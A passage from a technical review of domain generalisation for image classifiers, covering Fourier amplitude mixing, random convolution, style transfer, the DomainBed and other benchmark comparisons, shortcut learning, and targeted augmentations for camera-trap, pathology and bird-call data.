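The program draws $\lambda$ at random between 0 and a chosen maximum, repeats the calculation for each colour channel, and keeps the label of $x$. The method does not need a second network.

To test whether phase contains what a classifier needs, they trained networks on one PACS style at a time, using images rebuilt with constant amplitude. This gave higher accuracy than training on the original images in ten of the twelve pairings of different training and test styles. For networks trained on cartoons and tested on sketches, the gain was 18.6 percentage points. The two exceptions were both tested on photographs, and the one trained on cartoons lost 11.5 points. Training on images rebuilt with constant phase lowered accuracy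 in eleven of the twelve pairings.

The phase-only images also closely resembled the output of edge detectors, but this is weaker evidence than it seems. Most of the amplitude in a natural image is in coarse waves, so setting all amplitudes equal strengthens fine detail, much as an edge detector does.

### How random convolution works

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Robust and Generalizable Visual Representation Learning via Random Convolutions*, replace each pixel with a weighted sum of the colour values in a $k \times k$ square around it. This method, random convolution, needs no style image or trained network. The program picks $k$ from 1, 3, 5 and 7 and draws new weights for each image from a normal distribution with variance $1/(3k^2)$. The sum has $3k^2$ terms, so this variance keeps the output at roughly the same scale as the input.

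Patches that look alike before filtering also look alike afterwards, so a lawn may turn purple and grainy but remains one region with the same boundary. The filter size $k$ sets the smallest shape that is preserved. With $k = 1$ the filter only recolours the image, and with $k = 7$ it scrambles details a few pixels wide. One version also blends the result with the original image in random proportions.

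On handwritten digits, most of the benefit came from recolouring. Xu, Liu and colleagues trained a network on 10,000 plain digits and tested it on four other collections, some with coloured or cluttered backgrounds. Average accuracy was 53.5% without augmentation and 57.0% with colour jitter. Applying one-pixel filters to a tenth of the images raised it to 69.2%, and the full method reached 72.9%. A one-pixel filter can exchange colours or invert light and dark, so it covers a much wider range of changes than ordinary colour jitter.

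*Progressive Random Convolutions for Single Domain Generalization* (2023) replaces the single filter with a random convolution block to vary the style more while keeping the image's meaning.

### Results on photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches

Both papers tested their methods on PACS, holding out one style at a time. The networks differ, so each method is comparable only with its own baseline. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

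| Training | Photos | Art | Cartoons | Sketches | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, baseline | 95.9 | 77.6 | 76.8 | 69.5 | 79.9 |
| + amplitude mixing | 95.6 | 83.9 | 77.0 | 77.4 | 83.4 |
| AlexNet, baseline | 86.8 | 60.1 | 64.1 | 55.3 | 66.6 |
| + random convolution, blended | 86.6 | 61.7 | 64.1 | 69.7 | 70.5 |
| + penalty on differing predictions | 81.8 | 61.1 | 63.6 | 72.0 | 69.6 |

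Most of the gains were on sketches, though amplitude mixing also helped with art. The ResNet-18 baseline already included crops, flips and colour jitter, so these gains are in addition to any from those augmentations. Xu, Zhang and colleagues reached 84.5% by adding a teacher with averaged weights and a penalty on differences between predictions for the original and mixed images. The teacher and penalty gave 82.7% without amplitude mixing, so amplitude mixing accounts for only part of the improvement.

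A network's reliance on texture can also come from pretraining. When Xu, Liu and colleagues used random convolutions during pretraining on ImageNet but not during later training on PACS, accuracy on sketches was 69.2%, about as high as when they used them only on PACS. Using them in both stages raised accuracy to as much as 76.1%.

### The assumption that style is spurious and shape is core

*FOUND* (2025) applies amplitude mixing to object detection and states the assumption behind it, that phase mostly captures meaning and structure, while amplitude captures style, texture and lighting, which belong to the domain. Style transfer and random convolution depend on the same division between style and structure. In the terms of Gao and colleagues, all three methods treat style as the spurious feature $S$ and shape as the object $O$. This is wrong for datasets where texture is a core feature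 or shape is a shortcut.

The last row of the PACS table gives an example of useful texture. The penalty pushes the network to ignore whatever the random filters change, and accuracy on photographs fell by five percentage points. Xu, Liu and colleagues think accuracy fell because the network had learned textures from ImageNet that help to recognise other photographs. They also warn against using the method for fine-grained tasks, which might include telling apart two birds with the same outline but different plumage.

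Texture also matters in satellite images, where classes such as farmland and housing are patterns without a typical outline. Burgert and colleagues found that smoothing texture away also moderately reduced performance on tissue slides and blood cells. Style transfer on a tumour slide would remove the hospital's stain, but it could also remove the texture of the cell nuclei.

Amplitude and phase only approximately separate style from content. An image with zero amplitude everywhere is blank, whatever its phase. *Domain Generalisation via Domain Adaptation* (2023) trains a network to generate difficult new amplitudes, but blends them with the originals because unrestricted changes could destroy the content.

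### From game images to real streets

Earlier studies disagreed about which styles to use and how many. Eisenhardt, Schaumlöffel and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Randomization through Style Transfer for Enhanced Domain Generalization*, varied these choices one at a time. They trained networks for segmentation, which means assigning a class such as road, car or person to every pixel, on images from the video game *Grand Theft Auto V* and tested them on three collections of real street photographs.

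The measure is mean intersection over union. For each class, intersection over union is the number of pixels that the network correctly assigns to the class, divided by the number that either the network or the true annotation assigns to it. The score is the average over 19 classes, in per cent.

| Training of ResNet-18 | BDD100K | Cityscapes | Mapillary Vistas | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game images, no stylisation | 17.1 | 20.4 | 31.9 | 23.1 |
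| One stylised version each, from 10,000 paintings | 29.0 | 33.9 | 34.5 | 32.5 |
| Full recipe | 30.3 | 37.1 | 35.9 | 34.4 |

The full recipe uses several stylised versions of each image, mixes them with the originals at a ratio of 80 to 20, and adds colour distortion. Most of the improvement came from stylisation itself. The gains were uneven, at 12 to 13 points on two collections and under 3 points on Mapillary Vistas, where the baseline was already much better.

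The number of styles mattered a lot. With 15 paintings, stylisation did only about as well as plain colour distortion, which takes far less computation. Making three versions of each image from the same 15 paintings helped, but less than using 10,000 paintings once each. With few styles, a network may be able to learn what a car looks like in each of them.

The complexity of the paintings' textures made no measurable difference. The average score was 32.1 with the simplest paintings, 32.2 with the intermediate ones and 32.2 with the most complex. Schwonberg and Gottschalk (2025) report in *Domain Generalization for Semantic Segmentation* that an earlier method filtered out very simple and very complex paintings because they seemed to do harm. Eisenhardt and colleagues think such effects average out in a pool of 10,000 paintings.

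Paintings also worked better as style sources than real street photographs from the test collections, which is surprising because the network has to handle those domains. Street photographs may be too similar to one another, so that the textures of road and sky remain recognisable after the transfer. If so, covering a wide range matters more than imitating the new domain, as with hue shifts on Colored MNIST.

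They tested whether the results hold for transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, by comparing ResNet-50 with DeiT-S16, a transformer of similar size. Both models used a newer segmentation design than the ResNet-18 experiments did.

| Network | Game images only | Colour distortion | Full recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 31.5 | 37.9 | 40.7 |
| DeiT-S16 | 35.1 | 36.5 | 40.0 |

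Colour distortion helped the transformer much less, raising its score on Cityscapes from 33.0 to 38.7 but slightly lowering it on the other two collections. Eisenhardt and colleagues suggest that transformers depend less on texture. Differences in training could also be responsible, since Burgert and colleagues found that a standard vision transformer and a ResNet-50 with modern training depended on shape and texture to a similar extent. The full recipe helped both networks, but it includes colour distortion and the unstylised originals, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of stylisation.

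Stylisation can also blur small objects and make classes with distinctive textures look the same. In one ResNet-50 version of the experiment, the full recipe raised the score for roads from 44.6 to 80.2, while the score for trains, a rare class, fell from 3.5 to 2.8.

The choice of pretrained network can matter more than the augmentation. On the same three collections, the full recipe reached 41.4 with a ResNet-101. Schwonberg and Gottschalk's survey of over 40 methods lists a best score of 48.0 for that network with ImageNet pretraining, and 68.3 for a method that adapts a large vision model pretrained on far more images. Those images probably include many real streets, so the score only partly measures generalisation from the game.

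### If networks are not biased towards texture, why does stylisation help?

The original argument for stylisation was that networks classify by texture, which changes between domains. Burgert and colleagues dispute that networks classify by texture, because an ordinary ResNet-50 relied more on local shapes, such as ears and paws, in their tests. Across the 1,000 ImageNet classes, it kept on average 62% of its accuracy without texture and 24% without local shape. It relied more on local shape than on texture for 88% of the classes.

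These tests measure what happens when texture is missing, but in a new domain texture may be misleading instead. A network that recognises a smooth grey cat might still classify a cat with elephant skin as an elephant. Burgert and colleagues note that when cues conflict, a network can rely on one because it is more salient, even if it doesn't need that cue otherwise. Hoak and colleagues found that texture alone can produce a confident answer. A network assigned over 25,000 pictures of pure texture to object classes with more than 96% confidence. Unlike their results on photographs, this one doesn't depend on guessing which texture a photograph contains. Stylised training images contain misleading textures, so they train the network against being misled by texture.

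Stylisation may also reduce reliance on local shape. The BagNet experiment showed that it makes small patches uninformative, which would include patches showing ears and paws. This explanation doesn't require assuming a texture bias, but the experiments so far don't test it directly.

Random convolution provides further evidence that a higher shape bias doesn't guarantee better accuracy in a new style. Xu, Liu and colleagues trained AlexNet on ImageNet with different versions of random convolution. One model had a shape bias of 54.9% and classified 16.9% of sketches correctly. Another had a lower shape bias, 48.2%, but classified slightly more sketches correctly, 18.1%. Training on Stylized-ImageNet, whose images are restyled with paintings, gave similar accuracy on sketches (17.6%), while ordinary training gave 10.3%.

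### Backgrounds, companion objects and position

All three methods preserve shortcuts that have a recognisable outline. A photograph of a graduate restyled as a painting still shows the mortarboard, and a chest X-ray with new textures still shows the hospital's metal token. If a photograph of a waterbird on a lake is restyled as a painting, the water may be harder for the network to recognise if it relied on ripples and colour, but the shoreline and reeds remain.

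For position, this follows from the Fourier formula. Moving an object by $a$ rows and $b$ columns on a plain background gives

$$\mathcal{F}(x_{\text{moved}})(u,v) = e^{-j2\pi\left(\frac{ua}{H} + \frac{vb}{W}\right)}\,\mathcal{F}(x)(u,v).$$

The extra factor has magnitude 1, so it changes only the phase. The network that distinguished stars from moons by their corner of the image relied on phase information, which amplitude mixing preserves by design.

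The street experiments can't reveal this weakness because layout is useful there, with roads at the bottom and sky at the top in both the game and real cities. Camera traps are a harder test, and frequency mixing has helped there too. In *D-GAP* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a version that also uses unlabelled photographs from the new cameras raised macro F1 on iWildCam from 31.2 to 35.6. The gain may come from amplitude mixing's changes to colour and lighting, which also differ between cameras, so the network may still be using backgrounds.

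## What do the large benchmark comparisons show, and what do they measure?

Most of the results so far come from papers that introduced a method and chose their own baseline. A new method can look better than it is if its inventors tuned it more carefully than the baseline. Three large studies reduced this problem by running many methods under the same conditions.

### DomainBed

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, a program that trains and tests different methods on the same datasets. The first version compared ERM with eight specialised methods on seven datasets: Colored MNIST, Rotated MNIST, PACS, VLCS, Office-Home, Beery and colleagues' camera-trap photographs, and DomainNet, a large collection of images in six styles. The researchers held out each domain in turn, tried 20 random settings for each method and repeated the whole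 study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

In DomainBed, no method beat ERM's average accuracy by more than one percentage point. ERM also did better than previously published methods. On PACS, for example, it reached 85.7%, compared with 84.5% for the best earlier result. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026), a similar later benchmark, concludes that the gains reported before DomainBed came largely from inconsistent evaluation.

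But this ERM baseline already included augmentation. On the five non-digit datasets, every method was trained with random crops, horizontal flips, colour jitter and greyscale conversion of 10% of the images. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspect that these augmentations contributed to ERM's strong results, along with careful tuning and a larger network (ResNet-50 instead of ResNet-18). They did not vary the augmentation, so we can't tell from the study how much it contributed.

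They used no augmentation on the two digit datasets. The domains in these datasets are artificial, so what changes between them is known. They ruled out rotating the digits in Rotated MNIST because that would use too much prior knowledge. This rule makes sense for comparing general-purpose methods, but it excludes the augmentations most likely to remove the shortcut.

The results also depended on how the researchers chose each method's settings. Researchers usually pick the settings with the highest accuracy on validation images from the training domains. "Oracle" selection uses images from the test domain, which a real user would not have. The table gives percentage accuracy in new domains for ERM and four of the other methods.

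| Method | All datasets, usual selection | All datasets, oracle | Colored MNIST, usual selection | Colored MNIST, oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 67.0 | 68.9 | 52.0 | 58.5 |
| Invariant risk minimization | 66.0 | 69.2 | 51.8 | 70.2 |
| Mixup across domains | 67.1 | 69.0 | 51.9 | 58.4 |
| CORAL | 67.2 | 69.1 | 51.7 | 57.6 |
| MMD | 66.8 | 69.4 | 51.8 | 63.4 |

On Colored MNIST, invariant risk minimization was no better than ERM when settings were chosen on validation images from the training domains, but almost 12 points better when they were chosen on images from the test domain (oracle selection). Colour also predicts the label in the training-domain validation images, so choosing settings on them favours networks that rely on colour. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) also found that networks with high validation accuracy often did badly in the test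 domain, and attributed this to the spurious correlation in the validation images. Choosing the strength of an augmentation on such images has the same problem.

DomainBed contains few tests in which a shortcut reverses. In the three domains of Colored MNIST, colour agrees with the label 90%, 80% and 10% of the time. When the 10% domain is the test domain, a network that has learned colour gets about 10% right. When either of the others is the test domain, the training data include the 10% domain, so colour agrees with the label in only 45% or 50% of the training images. The network then has to learn shape and gets about 75% right. The average over the three test domains is 53%, close to ERM's actual 52.0%. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence* (2022) reports the same pattern, with high accuracy in two domains and poor accuracy in the third.

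A method that removed the colour shortcut perfectly would gain about 65 points in one of the three tests on one of the seven datasets. That would raise its overall DomainBed average by only about three points.

### The study of 85,000 models

Wiles and colleagues compared 19 methods and trained over 85,000 models. They included augmentation among the methods they compared, instead of applying the same augmentation to every method. Four of their six datasets show simple shapes or toys (dSprites, Shapes3D, MPI3D and SmallNORB), and the other two are Camelyon17 and iWildCam.

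For each dataset, they chose one attribute, such as shape, as the label and another, such as colour, as a nuisance. They created each shift by selecting training images. To create a spurious correlation in Camelyon17, for instance, they selected slides so that each hospital's either all contained tumour or all did not, and added a limited number of slides in which hospital and tumour were uncorrelated. In the test images for this shift, the two attributes were independent.

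No method was best in every setting. Under spurious correlation, learned augmentation with CycleGAN, the image generator that Wang, Yi and colleagues used on PACS, gave the most consistent gains. Pretraining on ImageNet worked best when some attribute values were rare in training. When some values were missing from training, pretraining and the standard ImageNet augmentation ranked high most consistently.

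CycleGAN suits spurious correlations because it can create combinations of label and nuisance attribute that are missing from the training data. If one hospital supplied only healthy tissue, the generator can redraw another hospital's tumour slides in the first hospital's style. If the redrawing is perfect, the hospital no longer predicts the label. This method requires knowing each image's nuisance attribute, here the hospital, so CycleGAN was given information about the shortcut that augmentations such as RandAugment did not use. When the hospital nearly always predicts whether a slide shows a tumour, the generator might also learn to add or remove tumours when it changes the stain.

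CycleGAN's gains were smaller under the other two shifts, probably because it learns only the styles in its training data and can't produce the stain of a hospital outside that data.

Among hand-designed augmentations, standard ImageNet augmentation generally helped, but RandAugment, AugMix and AutoAugment gave inconsistent results. Wiles and colleagues conclude that an augmentation helps when it imitates an attribute that really varies. Colour jitter was essential on Shapes3D and MPI3D, where the nuisance attribute was the object's colour, but it lowered accuracy on Camelyon17.

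They also tested RandAugment's operations one at a time, applying each to a random selection of images. Inverting the colours improved results on dSprites and Shapes3D but worsened them on MPI3D, SmallNORB and iWildCam. No operation gave a large improvement on every dataset. They attribute this to networks wasting capacity on learning to ignore changes that never occur in the test images. The operations may also have destroyed useful information, such as the contrast between the two dyes on a tissue slide, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

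The choice of label also mattered. When the task on dSprites was to name the colour, with shape as the nuisance, every method was almost perfect on shapes it had never seen, but performance varied between methods when the task was to name the shape. This fits the finding of Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues that networks rely more on features that are easy to extract, since colour is easier to extract than shape.

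With smaller training sets, hand-designed augmentation did poorly, while pretraining and CycleGAN still helped. Generic augmentation did help with few examples in Gao and colleagues' simulations, but there it resampled only noise, whereas RandAugment's operations can also damage useful features.

### The study of 1,330 models

*An Empirical Study on Distribution Shift Robustness* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2022) examined how augmentation and pretraining combine. The study used Waterbirds, Camelyon17, iWildCam, DomainNet and FMoW, a satellite image dataset with far fewer images from some regions, such as Africa, than from others. It first compared ERM with and without augmentation, using each dataset's usual pretrained network.

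| Dataset | Measure | No augmentation | With augmentation | With Mixup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 | accuracy at a new hospital (%) | 70.8 | 82.0 | 91.8 |
| iWildCam | macro F1 at new cameras | 32.0 | 32.2 | 32.8 |
| FMoW | accuracy in the worst region (%) | 34.8 | 34.8 | 36.8 |
| Waterbirds | worst-group accuracy (%) | 63.7 | 80.7 | 82.6 |

The augmentation was RandAugment on the first three datasets, and crops and flips on Waterbirds. The gain was large on Camelyon17 and negligible on iWildCam, as one would expect, since RandAugment can change a slide's colours but not the background behind an animal.

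However, accuracy on Camelyon17 had a standard deviation of about 7 points across runs, both with and without augmentation. The gain also seems to conflict with Wiles and colleagues' finding that colour jitter hurts performance there. Both results could hold if most of the gain came from other operations in RandAugment, such as contrast changes, but Liu and colleagues did not test the operations separately.

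Crops and flips alone probably don't explain the Waterbirds gain, since neither replaces the background. Liu and colleagues also followed the common practice on Waterbirds of sampling every group equally often, which weakens the correlation between bird and background. If the baseline without augmentation used ordinary sampling, the difference in sampling could explain much of the gain.

They then trained seven pretrained networks with five methods. The networks were ResNet-50s and vision transformers, pretrained with or without labels on 1.3 million or 14 million ImageNet pictures. Three of the methods were ERM with ordinary augmentation, ERM with Mixup, and ERM with GroupMix, a version of Mixup that gives more weight to small groups. The other two were CORAL and GroupDRO, which gives more weight to groups with a high loss.

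The choice of pretrained network usually mattered more than the method. With ordinary augmentation, macro F1 on iWildCam ranged from 28.4 to 40.9 depending on the network. Averaged over the networks, the methods ranged only from 35.4 to 37.0, apart from GroupDRO, which scored 18.0. On Camelyon17, Mixup's advantage disappeared when averaged over the seven networks, with 90.6% compared with 91.1% for ordinary augmentation. A gain measured with one pretrained network may therefore not hold for another.

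Liu and colleagues used augmentation in all of these runs, so the second experiment compares kinds of augmentation but can't show whether augmentation matters less with better pretraining.

### Why the three studies can all be right

DomainBed is often cited as evidence that nothing beats ordinary training, while Wiles and colleagues report that augmentation and pretraining often do. The two studies used different baselines. DomainBed's ERM baseline on the photographs and drawings already included pretraining and augmentation, and the study tested whether a specialised training method could improve on it. Wiles and colleagues measured how much pretraining and augmentation improve a plain network.

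The two studies largely agree on the question they both address. Wiles and colleagues found that specialised domain generalization methods gave limited gains and were rarely much better than hand-designed augmentation. The best of these methods was usually DANN, which trains a network's features so that a second network can't tell which domain an image came from.

CycleGAN's largest gains came from training data with a deliberate correlation between the nuisance and the label, whereas DomainBed has only one dataset of that kind. DomainBed never tested an augmentation aimed at a known shortcut, so it doesn't show that one would fail.

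### A change of style is different from a change of correlation

*OoD-Bench* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2021) proposes a way to measure these differences between datasets, based on the features $z$ that do not determine the label, such as colour or drawing style. Diversity shift occurs when some values of such a feature appear only in training or only in the new domain. Correlation shift occurs when the same values appear in both but are related to the label differently.

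Let $p$ be the distribution of the training data and $q$ that of the test data. Let $\mathcal{S}$ be the set of feature values that occur in only one of them and $\mathcal{T}$ the set that occurs in both. The two shifts are

$$D_{\text{div}} = \frac{1}{2}\int_{\mathcal{S}} |p(z) - q(z)|\,dz,$$

$$D_{\text{cor}} = \frac{1}{2}\int_{\mathcal{T}} \sqrt{p(z)\,q(z)}\,\sum_{y} |p(y \mid z) - q(y \mid z)|\,dz.$$

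Both lie between 0 and 1. In Colored MNIST, half of the digits are red and half are green in every domain, so considering colour alone, the diversity shift is zero. Colour agrees with the label 85% of the time in the pooled training data and 10% of the time in the test data. For each colour, the sum over the two labels is therefore $0.75 + 0.75 = 1.5$, and the correlation shift is

$$D_{\text{cor}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(0.5 \times 1.5 + 0.5 \times 1.5) = 0.75.$$

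If we describe each PACS image only by its style and hold out sketches for testing, the training and test data share no styles. The diversity shift is therefore 1 and the correlation shift is 0.

Nobody has a list of the relevant features for real images, so Ye and colleagues train a network to distinguish training images from test images. They then estimate $p$ and $q$ from the features it learns. Unlike the domain classifier of Ilse and colleagues, this network also receives the label, so it can detect a changed relation between colour and label. The method needs labelled images from the test domain. Researchers can therefore use it to sort benchmarks by kind of shift, but a hospital can't use it to predict the shift in its own slides before it has labelled some of them.

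Most datasets have mainly one kind of shift. PACS, Office-Home, the camera traps and Camelyon17 have mainly diversity shift. Colored MNIST, NICO (objects photographed in different contexts) and a modified CelebA have mainly correlation shift. Most of the training methods that Ye and colleagues tested beat ERM on at most one of the two groups. On the datasets with diversity shift, ERM averaged 70.5% and the best method averaged 71.1%.

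An augmentation can do well on PACS without removing a shortcut in the way Colored MNIST requires. For the sketch domain, it only has to make the network use outlines in addition to colour and texture. The network may still rely on colour whenever it is present, which matters less if the new domain lacks colour than if colour is misleading there.

The distinction is not absolute, because a feature that takes on new values can also be misleading. In the linear model of Gao and colleagues, every new camera brings a diversity shift, but much of the error comes from spurious features.

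Even with correlation shift, the benefit of removing a shortcut depends on the amount of training data. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) used a version of Colored MNIST to compare training on greyscale digits, which contain no colour to rely on, with other training methods. With 500 training images, accuracy in the new domain was 82.0% with greyscale digits, 72.0% with invariant risk minimization and 69.0% with ERM. With 2,000 images, the figures were 93.0%, 91.0% and 90.0%. The shortcut seems to have been less misleading here than in the original dataset, where ERM does far worse.

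Benchmarks designed around known shortcuts also give conflicting results. In *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) found that the best methods on one benchmark can perform poorly on another, and that some benchmarks do not measure a method's performance meaningfully. They advise choosing a method by its results on the benchmark most similar to the problem being solved.

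### When can a benchmark reveal a shortcut?

On many benchmarks, models with higher accuracy in the training domains also have higher accuracy in new ones. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) found that this correlation was strong across many kinds of network on iWildCam and FMoW, and weaker on Camelyon17. The correlation suggests that improving a model in the ordinary way also makes it work better in new domains.

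On some benchmarks, models with higher accuracy in the training domains also have higher accuracy in the new domain, a pattern called accuracy on the line. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that these benchmarks can't test whether a method removes shortcuts, because the two accuracies should not rise together if relying on a shortcut raises one and lowers the other. They derive conditions under which a shift reveals that a model uses spurious features, and prove that accuracy on the line disappears when those conditions hold. Most of the leading datasets they checked showed accuracy on the line.

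In Colored MNIST, for example, a network that uses only colour has an accuracy in a new domain equal to the share of digits whose colour agrees with the label. A network that uses only shape gets 75%. If colour agreed with the label for 80% of the digits in the new domain, the colour network would score higher, and an augmentation that removed colour would appear harmful. The test favours the shape network only if the agreement falls below 75%. Salaudeen et al. state a similar condition in general terms in *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*: outside the training domains, the spurious correlation must reverse or become sufficiently weak.

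Medical images can fail this condition too. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a dataset of chest X-rays in which many patients with a collapsed lung already had a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis. A network that detects the tube would also do well at a second hospital whose X-rays show treated patients, but it would fail on patients who still need a diagnosis.

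A strong overall correlation can also hide groups of images on which a shortcut lowers accuracy. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained between several hundred and several thousand models on each dataset and recorded which images from the new domain each model classified correctly. They searched for a large set of images on which models with higher in-domain accuracy did worse. The table gives the largest set they found with a correlation of about −0.3 or lower.

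| Dataset | Images from the new domain | Largest set with negative correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 55,000 (77%) |
| Camelyon17, one hospital | 146,722 | 60,000 (41%) |
| VLCS | 2,656 | 800 (30%) |
| Camera traps | 6,122 | 1,500 (25%) |
| PACS, sketches | 3,929 | 250 (6%) |

For the chest X-rays, the correlation was 0.86 over all images and −0.60 over the selected 55,000. The small set for PACS fits Ye and colleagues' finding that PACS has mainly diversity shift.

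A search for images with a negative correlation could find some by chance, so the researchers tested each set on models they had not used to select it. Random sets of images kept the positive correlation, and the correlation was close to zero on the most frequently misclassified images, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the negative correlation. In the camera-trap data, the selected photographs included partly hidden bobcats and infrared pictures, while the rest included centred bobcats in daylight. But the method doesn't identify the shortcut, and automatic descriptions of the selected images were unreliable, so researchers can't yet use it to choose an augmentation.

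Accuracy on the line is also an imperfect sign of whether a dataset contains a shortcut, because it depends on how the models are trained as well as on the data. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) trained networks on a version of Colored MNIST in which colour was less predictive in the test data than in the training data. The correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy was negative when the training labels contained errors and the networks memorised them. It was positive when the labels were correct or training stopped early, even though colour still predicted the label in the training data.

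### Pretraining can make new domains familiar

Most networks in these benchmarks were pretrained on millions of other images, so the test domain may not be new to them. On PACS, for example, ERM in DomainBed scored 97.8% when photographs were the held-out style and 79.1% when sketches were. The 97.8% is weak evidence of generalising from drawings to photographs, because the network had already learned from ImageNet photographs.

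*Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) looked for signs of this leakage by comparing fine-tuning, which updates all of a pretrained network's weights, with linear probing, which trains only a new final layer. Linear probing did better in new domains when the network was pretrained on labelled images, which suggests that the original features already suited the test images. This advantage disappeared with self-supervised pretraining, which uses no labels. The evidence is indirect because fine-tuning could also damage features that are useful for reasons other than leakage.

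The paper recommends self-supervised pretraining or training from scratch. Its 2024 version adds that PACS and VLCS are too small for training from scratch. Self-supervised pretraining reduces the leakage but doesn't rule it out, because it still exposes the network to images in many styles.

The problem is larger for CLIP, a network trained to match web images with their captions. The web contains drawings, cartoons and paintings as well as photographs, so CLIP's training data probably included every style in PACS and DomainNet. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) divided part of LAION, a huge collection of captioned web images, into natural images and renditions such as drawings. When CLIP was trained on only one of the two, its ability to generalise to other domains fell to about the level of networks trained on ImageNet. Much of its apparent robustness therefore came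 from training on the test styles, and training on more images did not make up for missing styles.

ERM with a ResNet-50 reached 41.2% on DomainNet in DomainBed, while HyperAI's leaderboard *Domain Generalization On Domainnet* lists several CLIP-based methods at 62% to 66%. The highest of these, PromptStyler, is "source-free", meaning that it doesn't train on images from any of DomainNet's domains, so its score must come mainly from CLIP's pretraining.

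*Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* (2024) divided DomainBed's test images by how closely the pretrained network already matched each image with its class name. Recent methods did very well on images with a close match, but every method struggled on the rest. Some of those remaining images may be hard to recognise for other reasons, so unfamiliar domains may not explain all of the low scores.

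Large pretrained models can still rely on shortcuts. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested vision-language models on questions about images with spurious correlations, and the best one scored 37.9%. Newer models may do better, but high accuracy on PACS or DomainNet would not show that they do, because a model can have learned every style in those datasets and still use grass to recognise a cow.

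## Do augmentations designed for a known shortcut work better?

The large comparisons mostly tested augmentations not designed for the dataset being tested. Gao and colleagues built a targeted augmentation for each of three datasets and compared it with generic augmentations and with training methods meant to make a network ignore the domain. The targeted augmentation performed best in new domains on all three datasets.

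### How the three augmentations work

For iWildCam, the augmentation is selective copy-paste, which pastes each animal only onto backgrounds from training cameras that have recorded its species. Automatic tools had already outlined the animals, and the backgrounds come from the 48,021 of 129,809 training photographs that contain no animal. If only one training camera has recorded a species, every new background for that species comes from that camera, so the network can still associate the species with that place.

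For Camelyon17, Gao and colleagues used stain colour jitter, which pathology researchers had developed earlier. It starts from the fact that dyes absorb light multiplicatively, so the logarithm of a pixel's colour values $x$ is a sum of contributions from the dyes. A fixed matrix $M$ holds the colour of each dye. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents $\log 0$, the amounts of dye at the pixel are

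$$S = -\log(x)\,M^{-1}.$$

The program changes these amounts at random and converts them back to colours:

$$x' = \exp\left[-(\alpha S + \beta)M\right].$$

Here $\alpha$ is close to 1 and $\beta$ is close to 0, each varying by at most 0.05 or 0.1. Suppose a cell nucleus contains 0.8 units of haematoxylin and the tissue beside it contains 0.2. With $\alpha = 1.1$ and $\beta = -0.05$, the new amounts are 0.83 and 0.17, so the slide looks different but the nucleus still stands out from the tissue.

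The third dataset, BirdCalls, contains 4,897 short recordings from 12 microphones in Hawaii, the northeastern United States and the southwestern Amazon. The network has to name the bird species, if any, from a spectrogram, a picture of the sound with time on one axis and frequency on the other. Some background sounds, such as local insect calls, indicate the region and are therefore useful, like habitat in the camera-trap photographs. The program cuts out a bird call and pastes it onto a recording without birds from the same region. It then jitters the colours of the spectrogram to imitate microphones with different volume settings.

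### Results in new domains

The table gives scores in new domains. Dashes mark combinations without a reported result. SpecAugment is an audio augmentation that hides random bands of time or frequency, and the random filters remove high or low frequencies.

| Augmentation | iWildCam (macro F1) | Camelyon17 (accuracy, %) | BirdCalls (macro F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.2 | 65.2 | 27.8 |
| Mixup | 28.9 | 69.4 | 26.3 |
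| CutMix | 28.4 | 60.9 | – |
| Cutout | 32.6 | – | – |
| RandAugment | 33.3 | 75.3 | – |
| SpecAugment | – | – | 22.8 |
| Random filters | – | – | 31.8 |
| Targeted | 36.5 | 90.5 | 37.8 |

The targeted augmentations beat the best alternative by 3.2, 15.2 and 6.0 points. Some generic augmentations also helped, especially RandAugment on the two image datasets and random filters on BirdCalls. Others lowered the score: Mixup and CutMix on iWildCam, CutMix on Camelyon17, and Mixup and SpecAugment on BirdCalls. Gao and colleagues suggest that these methods can distort useful features, for example by mixing cells from two pieces of tissue.

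On BirdCalls, colour jitter alone scored 26.1, below training without augmentation, so the benefit of the targeted augmentation depends on the pasting. Gao and colleagues also checked that the recordings from the new microphones were not simply harder. A network trained on 365 of those recordings scored 51.9 on others from the same microphones, while one trained on recordings from the original microphones scored only 23.9 on them.

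The 90.5% on Camelyon17 is not directly comparable with results from general-purpose methods. Koh and colleagues planned a separate leaderboard for those methods that would bar colour augmentation, because it uses knowledge of how slides differ between hospitals.

### How much does keeping the useful features matter?

Gao and colleagues tested the selection rule by removing it. Pasting animals onto backgrounds from any training camera lowered the iWildCam score from 36.5 to 34.7, and pasting bird calls onto recordings from any region lowered the BirdCalls score from 37.8 to 33.7. The BirdCalls score at familiar microphones was about the same for both versions (76.0 and 75.6), so in-domain tests would not have revealed the harm.

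Another experiment tested whether the species rule works because it preserves the habitat. Pasting animals only onto backgrounds from the same country scored 36.7, almost the same as the species rule. This supports the explanation, but the test was crude because only about half of the cameras had known locations, and the researchers treated all the others as one country.

Still, indiscriminate pasting beat every generic augmentation on both datasets. On iWildCam, it gained 4.5 points over no augmentation, compared with 6.3 for selective pasting. Most of the benefit therefore came from changing the background at all, and a smaller part from choosing a suitable one.

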